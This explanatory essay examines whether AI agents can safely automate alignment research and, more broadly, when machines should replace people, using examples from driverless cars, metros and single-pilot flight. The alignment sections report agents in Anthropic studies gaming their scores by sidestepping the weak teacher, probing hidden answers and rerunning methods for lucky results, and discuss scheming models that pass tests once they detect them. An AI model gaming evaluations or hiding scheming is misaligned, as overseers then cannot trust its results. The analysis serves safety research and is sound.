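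They think a safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. One is judging how much indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, reveals about a powerful AI. Researchers have to rely on this evidence because they can't safely give the AI a chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Another task is combining the results of many studies whose errors may be related.

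Scientists have often judged badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea because of later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. They were able to correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas, and a wrong idea about light did little harm in the meantime. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake by releasing a dangerous AI. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the same institute, calls tasks with this risk "unsafe to verify".

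An assessment can be wrong because a study reached a false conclusion, for example that an honesty test works when it doesn't. It can also be wrong if every study is correct but somebody combines them badly.

### Why might AI's errors be harder to catch?

People make both kinds of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers might find AI's mistakes harder to catch.

Developers train AI partly on human approval, so it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training removes 90% of the errors that reviewers would catch and none of the others, the agent makes only 28 errors, of which reviewers catch eight. Its work looks much better, but the same 20 errors get through. The remaining errors are harder to catch on average, though the final result is no worse. It would be worse if training also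 taught agents to make weak work look convincing.

AI may also make mistakes that reviewers might not look for because human researchers are unlikely to make them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the AI being tested could infer from the filename that it was in a test. This mistake is easy to fix once a reviewer notices it.

Copies of an agent have the same training and internal settings, so they are likely to make the same mistakes in their research. Even models from different companies have strongly correlated errors.

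The amount of work also matters, because agents can produce far more papers than people can read closely, and more papers can contain more hidden connections. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers made fewer comments per line, though cleaner code would also need fewer comments. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents resolved only 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Those who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than the others. These results are about code, and they don't show whether people would have caught more of a human programmer's defects.

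Finally, an AI much more capable than people might make arguments that no person can follow. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it without AI's help, and work stops if they can't. Such audits could reveal that people have stopped reading what they approve, but they couldn't enable people to check an argument that is beyond their understanding.

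### Ten papers and one assumption

Invented numbers make the example of ten papers that all rest on one unproved assumption easier to judge. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI is scheming. Each paper reports a different test that the AI passed. An AI that isn't scheming passes every test. A scheming AI passes any one test half the time if it can't tell that it is being tested, and passes every test if it can. The shared assumption is that it can't tell, and there is a 10% chance that this is wrong.

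Each paper can correctly report that a scheming AI would pass its test 55% of the time, since $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$. A reader who treats the papers as independent calculates $0.55^{10}$, and concludes that a scheming AI would pass all ten only 0.25% of the time. The true figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 10.1\%$$

Combining these figures with the initial 20% by Bayes' rule gives the remaining risk that the AI is scheming:

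| Tests passed | Risk if the papers were independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten papers, the reader's estimate is about 40 times too low, although no paper contains an error. Another 90 papers of the same kind would hardly reduce the true risk. Research on the assumption itself would help much more. If such research had cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten tests would be about 0.3%.

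Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others may be unknown, or may stop holding when a new AI gains an ability that earlier ones lacked. A developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

The same arithmetic applies to papers by people. Replacing human authors with AI changes the risk only if it changes the quality of the tests or how many assumptions the tests share. Suppose five human teams write two papers each, and each team relies on a different assumption with a 10% chance of being false. The risk after all ten tests is about 0.09%. Suppose instead that AI writes ten papers that all rely on one such assumption. Its tests are better, and a scheming AI passes each only 30% of the time if the assumption holds. Each AI paper is stronger evidence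 than any human paper, but the ten together leave a risk of 2.4%, so the AI's research is worse as a whole.

But the human teams might share an assumption too. If all ten human papers relied on the same one, the remaining risk would be 2.5%, and the AI papers would be slightly better. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share biases, methods and ideas. The field is also small. Transformer's figures imply that about 600 people worked full time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025, and many of them presumably read the same papers. Nobody seems to have measured whether their conclusions about AI safety are more independent than those of several AI agents.

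Readers may also trust AI-written papers less once they know that the papers contain hidden errors. A large body of AI research might then add little to what they already believed, which would waste effort but be less dangerous than false confidence.

### What happened when AI did the research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of automated researchers on problems that do have an answer key. A weak model had to teach a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The weak model often misjudged which of two chatbot replies was better. Each training method received a score from 0, if the strong model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers.

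Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers next tried two of the agents' methods on new subjects. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on code. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this second method relied heavily on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the half-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

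Because the researchers had correct answers for code, they discovered that the second method didn't work there, though the chat and mathematics results alone might have suggested it would. They wouldn't have correct answers about whether a more capable AI is scheming.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was usually right. Agents also worked out some hidden answers by changing one submitted answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

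When the nine agents chose their own starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas. They still scored almost three times as high as the people, and did better when the researchers gave each agent a different, vaguely worded direction. The amount of overlap between agents with the same weights therefore depends partly on the directions they are given, but varying those directions can't remove a false belief that every copy holds.

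### Ten failures with a score

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model, and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. Three to five public tests determined the score, and the researchers kept a further test hidden from the agents.

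Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The top method also improved results on the hidden test for all ten problems. The best methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

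The comparison was unfair because the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people had one attempt and no feedback. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

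A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed the same things they did.

The study's checks largely missed a decline in models' ability to follow instructions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study, reports that instruction-following fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so every method passed. But if instruction-following were equally likely to rise or fall, it would fall in all ten only about once in a thousand times. The experiments weren't fully independent, because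 they used the same 200 test prompts, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

The experiment closest to the handover plan used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to train an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet chose its method by repeatedly running the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. The audit covered only ten problems, so it couldn't detect any others Opus might have had.

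### How much can ordinary science check?

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argued in an April 2025 essay that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. The essay addresses the same difficulty as the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which appeared a year later.

Carlsmith divides research by how people check it. Some work succeeds if a number goes up, as in both of Anthropic's studies. Other work is more like ordinary science, where researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but can test a doubtful interpretation with another experiment. People have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology, and Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the same group. Companies also have a strong financial reason to work out how to check AI's work, because they want to automate other sciences.

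A third kind of research, which Carlsmith calls conceptual, has neither experiments nor proofs to settle disagreements. It includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, and people's record of judging it is much weaker. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on whether a debate between two AIs helps a person spot a bad argument. Carlsmith would also start with AI that only matches the best human researchers, because its work should be easier to check than that of a far more capable AI.

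This is persuasive for most of the daily work, but a safety assessment is partly conceptual, as Carlsmith acknowledges. *Automation collapse* explains why experiments can't remove that part. If people accept an AI's method because it passed experiments, they still need a reason to believe that an unsafe method would have failed those experiments. An AI could supply the reason, but then people would have to check its argument.

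Debate may not help much with combining evidence, either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing debate proposals break a claim into steps that follow logically from one another. But the steps in a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other in ways nobody fully knows. Another approach is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on them to do well on harder ones, but people who can't judge the harder tasks can't directly confirm that this has worked.

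In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) recommends tracking experimental research, conceptual research and training particular AI systems separately, because automating each has different requirements and risks. On that view, Anthropic's results are good evidence about automating experiments and model training, but much weaker evidence about automating decisions on what to measure.

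### Would AI do worse, or could nobody tell?

If agents were better than people at every task, including combining evidence and knowing when to doubt it, their safety assessments should usually be better too. Most of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues doesn't contradict this. It mainly implies that developers couldn't confirm that the agents had reached that point, because the plan's test for handing over the research requires people to grade work that they systematically misjudge.

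AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm if reviewers caught a much smaller share of them, or if its papers shared more assumptions. Whether this would happen depends on how large these differences are, which no one has measured for safety assessments.

Experiments support parts of the argument: agents have cheated in unexpected ways, converged on the same ideas and produced methods that failed elsewhere. But the claim that these problems would make an AI-written safety assessment worse than a human one rests on reasoning rather than experiments. Even the finding that agents converge lacks a proper human comparison. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already prominent in the human literature the agents had read.

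Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would narrow the gap. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a project whose results came out after the agents were trained, and check whether the agents reach the right conclusions. Non-experts could supervise work that experts can grade, much as experts may one day have to supervise AI. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. Repeating the trial with human researchers' errors would show whether AI errors are harder to catch.

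## When should a human role be given to a machine?

People who have to decide whether to hand over a role seldom have the evidence that would settle the matter. But they still have to decide, and leaving people in the role has costs of its own. One way to compare the options is to estimate how much each would lose in an average year:

$$L = nc + pD + \frac{K}{T} + R$$

Here $n$ is the number of ordinary errors a year, $c$ is their average cost, $p$ is the yearly chance of a rare failure in which many things go wrong together, and $D$ is the damage that failure does. $K$ is the one-off cost of switching to the machine, which is spread over the $T$ years the machine will last, and $R$ is the yearly cost of losing the ability to switch back. If people keep the job, the last two terms are zero. The task-by-task argument covers only the first term.

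### Fewer errors, bigger losses

Suppose people make 1,000 errors a year at \$10,000 each, which costs \$10 million. A machine makes 300 of these errors, which cost \$3 million, but each year it also has a one-in-twenty chance of a failure that costs \$200 million. That risk adds an expected \$10 million a year, so the machine's expected cost is \$13 million and people are the better choice. If the chance of failure is one in forty, the risk adds \$5 million, the total is \$8 million, and the machine is the better choice. The expected costs are equal when the chance of failure is 3.5% a year, or about one in 29.

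A trial does little to distinguish the two machines. The one-in-twenty machine has a 77% chance of running five years without a failure, and the one-in-forty machine has an 88% chance. If a manager initially thinks the two are equally likely, five clean years should only lower the estimated chance of having the worse machine to 47%. The expected cost is then \$10.3 million a year, slightly more than the cost of using people. It would take 16 clean years to bring the expected cost below \$10 million.

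These totals leave out the other two terms. Say that installation costs \$5 million and the machine lasts ten years. Say also that the \$200 million assumes experienced staff can do the work by hand until engineers fix the machine. If the firm has let them all go, the stoppage lasts longer and costs \$300 million. For the one-in-forty machine, the yearly costs in millions of dollars are then:

| | People | Machine, staff gone | Machine, some staff on standby |
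|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rare failures | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Changing over | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Losing the way back, or paying to keep it | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The machine is a better choice than the staff if the firm pays \$1 million a year to keep some of them on standby, but a worse one if they all leave. The firm wastes the money if the standby staff get so little practice that they can no longer do the job.

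A firm's owners may not bear the full loss from a failure. A firm worth \$100 million can't lose \$200 million, because it goes bankrupt first and its customers and creditors bear the rest. To its owners, the one-in-twenty machine costs \$3 million plus a twentieth of \$100 million, or \$8 million a year on average. They would gain by installing it, even though it does \$13 million of harm a year. Regulators and insurers therefore have reason to examine rare failures, even where firms can judge ordinary errors well themselves.

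### How much does a clean record prove?

Statisticians have a quick way to interpret a record without failures, which they call the rule of three. If the chance of failure is $p$ each time, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, then, somebody can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

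Ruling out the one-in-twenty machine in this way would take about 60 years. Twelve factories could provide 60 factory-years of evidence in five years, but only if their failures are independent. If the most likely trigger is a national power cut, a single cut would affect all twelve, so together they would provide little more evidence about that risk than one factory would.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimates that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A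 fleet of 10,000 could do it in six weeks.

Proving that self-driving cars are better than people takes much longer than proving that they are no worse. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's estimate that it would take 225 years of test driving to show that they cause 20% fewer deaths. Less serious crashes happen more often, so comparing those rates takes fewer miles. People have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that the cars crash no more often than people. But GlobalSpec quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million.

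Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, just short of the 275 million the test requires. The test allows no deaths, but Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so its figures don't show whether the cars would have passed. However, a large difference takes far fewer miles to establish than a small one, and Waymo's cars have a lower rate of these crashes than average drivers, by a margin far too large to be luck.

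Those miles provide little evidence of how the cars would handle conditions they haven't met, such as an earthquake. Developers also keep changing the software, and the record of an old version counts towards a new one only if the update hasn't introduced new faults.

### Changing the surroundings instead

Rare failures take so long to appear that it may be better to remove their causes, which usually means changing more than the worker. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) describes *plug-and-play automation*, in which a firm replaces the person in each existing task with a machine. Managers find this attractive because they can easily measure the effect of each swap and don't have to understand how the tasks depend on each other. Brynjolfsson contrasts it with redesigning the whole process. Putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops might have cut costs a bit, for example, but Amazon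 instead changed how people find, choose and buy books.

Brynjolfsson mainly wants firms to give people new abilities instead of replacing them. But a redesign can also make it safe to remove the person, as it did on driverless metros.

The driver of an ordinary metro train watches for people on the track and checks that nobody is caught in the doors. When the French city of Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, its stations had walls along the platform edge, with doors that opened only when a train had stopped behind them. Hardly anyone could fall onto the rails, so engineers didn't have to build a machine that could recognise a person falling as well as a driver can. Metros also run on closed tracks, and a train with a fault can usually stop, which is seldom safe for a car in fast traffic and impossible for an aircraft.

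The safety gain on driverless lines comes largely from the platform doors, which save lives with or without a driver. In Seoul, where most trains had drivers, full-height doors reduced suicides at stations by 89%, by one estimate. Removing the driver mostly improves the service, because the operator can run trains closer together and add more at short notice. When Paris converted its busy Line 1, the shortest gap between trains fell from 105 seconds to 85. Copenhagen's driverless metro typically reports a service reliability of 98 to 99%. Driverless trains also avoid one common-cause failure, a strike by drivers. During the French transport strike of December 2019, the two driverless lines in Paris kept running while most of the others closed or ran only at rush hour.

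Driverless trains have few accidents for the huge numbers of people they carry every day, but those accidents show that a redesign can create hazards as well as remove them. In 1993 a train in Osaka didn't stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019 a train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction because a broken wire kept the command to reverse from reaching its motors. In 2022 a passenger in Shanghai died after getting caught between a platform door and a driverless train, in a gap that exists only because of the doors.

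Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 on an unusually automated line, but didn't reach that rate until the end of June 2018. By then it had torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts and set up another assembly line in a large tent, where people did more of the work. In April 2018, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that excessive automation had been a mistake and that humans were underrated.

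Tesla's engineers spent months automating the job of laying fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. The robot kept failing, because robots are bad at picking up fluffy material. Eventually somebody asked what the mats were for. They were supposed to reduce noise, but tests found no difference without them, so Tesla dropped them.

The Tesla case shows the risk of automating a process before anyone knows which parts of it matter. Tesla could recover partly because many people still knew how to assemble a car by hand. The case isn't a counterexample to the task-by-task argument, however, since some of the robots were plainly worse than people at their tasks.

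### Can one pilot fly while the other sleeps?

Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Eventually, one pilot might fly the whole way. The autopilot already does most of the flying in cruise, and the manufacturers were developing more automation to support the lone pilot. EASA wanted the new arrangement to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights, so it was comparing whole systems rather than individual tasks.

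Dutch and German aerospace researchers surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran two simulator experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the experiment on emergencies, which used an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Nine crews each flew one scenario in which a passenger fell ill and got worse, and another in which two hydraulic systems failed roughly halfway between Scotland and Iceland.

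The captains left the cockpit before the trouble started and came back about two minutes after their first officers called. They then had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes, because people think poorly just after waking up, although the captains had not really slept and had spent the time in a briefing room or at a coffee bar.

The first officers mostly coped with the aircraft itself. The aircraft diagnosed its own faults, the checklists were clear, and the returning captains understood the situation quickly. Choosing where to land was harder. In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer decided to divert before the captain could take part, and in four of those the crew later corrected the choice of airport. One first officer had picked Lisbon, overlooking that a closed runway direction would force the crew to land with a strong tailwind.

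Waiting for the captain was also risky. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland, away from the British airports, while the display showed a warning to land as soon as possible. But nine crews are too few for statistics, and no crew faced the same emergencies with both pilots present from the start, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors a full crew would have avoided.

The other experiment, on fatigue, used an A320 simulator. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) write in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

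The final report also describes what a second pilot contributes just by being there. The pilots check each other's decisions, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this. A pilot also notices when the other falls ill. In a 1971 simulation, this took 90 seconds on average, even when the signs were subtle. Existing sensors can't reliably detect everything a colleague would, such as sweating or odd inputs. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

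The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours. A co-pilot allows the other pilot to take these breaks, though few people would list this among a co-pilot's tasks.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that flying alone is more dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't given them details of the new support systems, so they couldn't tell how much the systems would help.

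By January 2025, EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, EASA asked for further research and new cockpit technology, whose benefits would first have to be shown on flights with two pilots. But work on rules for these "smart cockpits" was on hold by the end of October 2025, according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026).

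Pilots' unions had campaigned hard against the idea. In *RCO Update*, an article for the largest of these unions, Francis (2025) reports that the idea's supporters didn't submit a working paper to that year's assembly of the United Nations' aviation agency. The union credits its campaign, but the lack of evidence probably also hurt the supporters' case. Developers are still working on AI for cockpits, and they showed some of it in Cologne in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

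EASA's caution has little downside. Flying with two pilots is already very safe, and Rutten and colleagues didn't expect airlines to save much unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

### Where waiting kills

On the roads, caution does much more harm. Average drivers covering the same distance as Waymo's cars would have had 841 more injury crashes. Pedestrians would have been hurt in 87 more crashes, and cyclists in 56 more. Regulators who had kept the cars off the streets until somebody proved them safe would have been responsible for many of those injuries, even though nobody would have blamed them. Kalra warned in 2016 that overly strict standards could prevent widespread use, which would be the only true test of safety.

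Suppose human error in an industry kills 100 people a year. A new machine would probably reduce that to 40, but there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw and would kill 250, so the expected number of deaths with the machine is 61 a year. A two-year study would reveal whether the flaw exists, but keeping people in the job during the study would lead to an expected 78 more deaths than adopting the machine immediately. Afterwards, the industry would use the machine only if it had no flaw, which would bring expected deaths down to 46 a year, 15 fewer than if it had adopted the machine without the study. It would therefore take more than five years after the study for the expected lives saved to make up for those lost during the delay.

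If the industry can go back to people, a better option is to introduce the machine at once, count the deaths for a year, and remove the machine if it has the flaw. Expected deaths over the first two years are then 107, compared with 200 during the study, so being able to change back is more valuable here than knowing the answer in advance.

That works because the flaw would show up within a year. The one-in-twenty machine would probably look fine for a decade, and by the time it failed, the firm might have nobody left who could do the work. When the danger is ordinary errors that people can count, the harm done by delay favours starting early and watching closely. Watching is much less useful when the danger is a rare failure that affects everything at once.

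Supporters of automation also object that machines have to meet a standard that people never met. A learner gets a driving licence after a test of less than an hour, and nobody asks them to drive 275 million miles without a death first. Even the two-pilot rule doesn't require both pilots to stay awake for the whole flight, because European guidance lets one nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Many pilots in the EASA survey also said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

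The objection is right about harm. A regulator who bans a machine because it kills 40 people, when the people it would replace kill 100, is choosing 60 more deaths. The comparison also has to include people's own rare failures, such as strikes, epidemics and fraud that stop work, which the \$10 million in the first example left out. If the people have a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a \$200 million failure, they cost an average of \$12 million a year, and the machine's break-even point moves from about one in 29 to one in 22.

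The objection is weaker when applied to evidence. An examiner can pass a learner after a short test because a century of crash records shows how such drivers usually turn out. A new program has no such history. Wrongly passing a learner also puts only one bad driver on the road, whereas a faulty update can put the same fault into thousands of cars overnight. A fair rule would allow machines to cause as much total harm as people do, but require more evidence about failures that the machines might share.

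### What to do before the handover

A firm can gather that evidence faster by staging emergencies instead of waiting for them. Suppose the one-in-twenty failure comes from power cuts, which happen once in five years on average and which the machine has a one-in-four chance of handling disastrously. Eleven staged power cuts without a disaster would rule out a one-in-four chance with 95% confidence. Without staging any, the firm would need nearly 60 years for the same confidence.

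The drill has to include everything the machine depends on, such as phone lines, remote workers and the fire brigade, or it will miss failures like Waymo's queue. Even then, it covers only the emergencies that somebody thought of, and it is most informative when its designers want the machine to fail.

The firm can also measure shared failures directly. It can show the same faults to every copy of the machine and to the people the machine would replace, then count how often all the copies miss the same fault and how often all the people do. For the factory with three checkers, an afternoon of testing with a few hundred faulty parts would be more useful than years of individual error rates.

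If the copies do fail together, using different machines may help, but spare capacity is as important as variety. Suppose the firm splits the work between two machines of different designs, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of failing in a given year. If losing one machine does half the damage, or \$100 million, the expected loss stays at \$10 million a year, because failures are twice as frequent and half as bad. But if the working machine can take over from the failed one, and this cuts the damage from a single failure to \$40 million, the expected loss from rare failures falls to about \$4.3 million a year, and the two machines do better than the people.

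Keeping people who can do the job by hand makes sense only if they could take over when needed. To keep their skills up, an airline can give its pilots regular practice, and a hospital can have its doctors read some scans unaided. A metro doesn't need standby drivers for every train if the trains can stop safely and staff can walk the passengers out. If nobody could do the work by hand fast enough, a human backup only makes the system look safer, and the money is better spent on a way to shut the machine down safely.

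Replacing people in stages limits the damage from a mistake. But if the machine does most of every job while a person watches, the firm learns how well that mixture works, which may be worse than either alone. It learns more by giving the machine the entire job in a few places and leaving people in charge elsewhere. It can then compare the two fairly, and the people stay in practice. Paris did something similar on Line 1, where trains with and without drivers shared the track for about a year until the last drivers left, by which time every station on the line had platform doors.

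Conditions attached to a trial do little unless somebody checks that they are met. In September 2026 the American aviation regulator announced that it would end exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna business jets designed for two. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), the regulator had found incomplete training records, improper checks and some falsified documents, and 13 of 14 holders of one type of exemption had lost it or failed to get it extended. Those exemptions concerned people rather than machines, but a firm that promises to keep its staff in practice or to report every near miss will be similarly tempted to cut corners once the machine seems to be working well. It helps to write down which results would end the trial before it starts, because nobody yet has a reason to explain them away.
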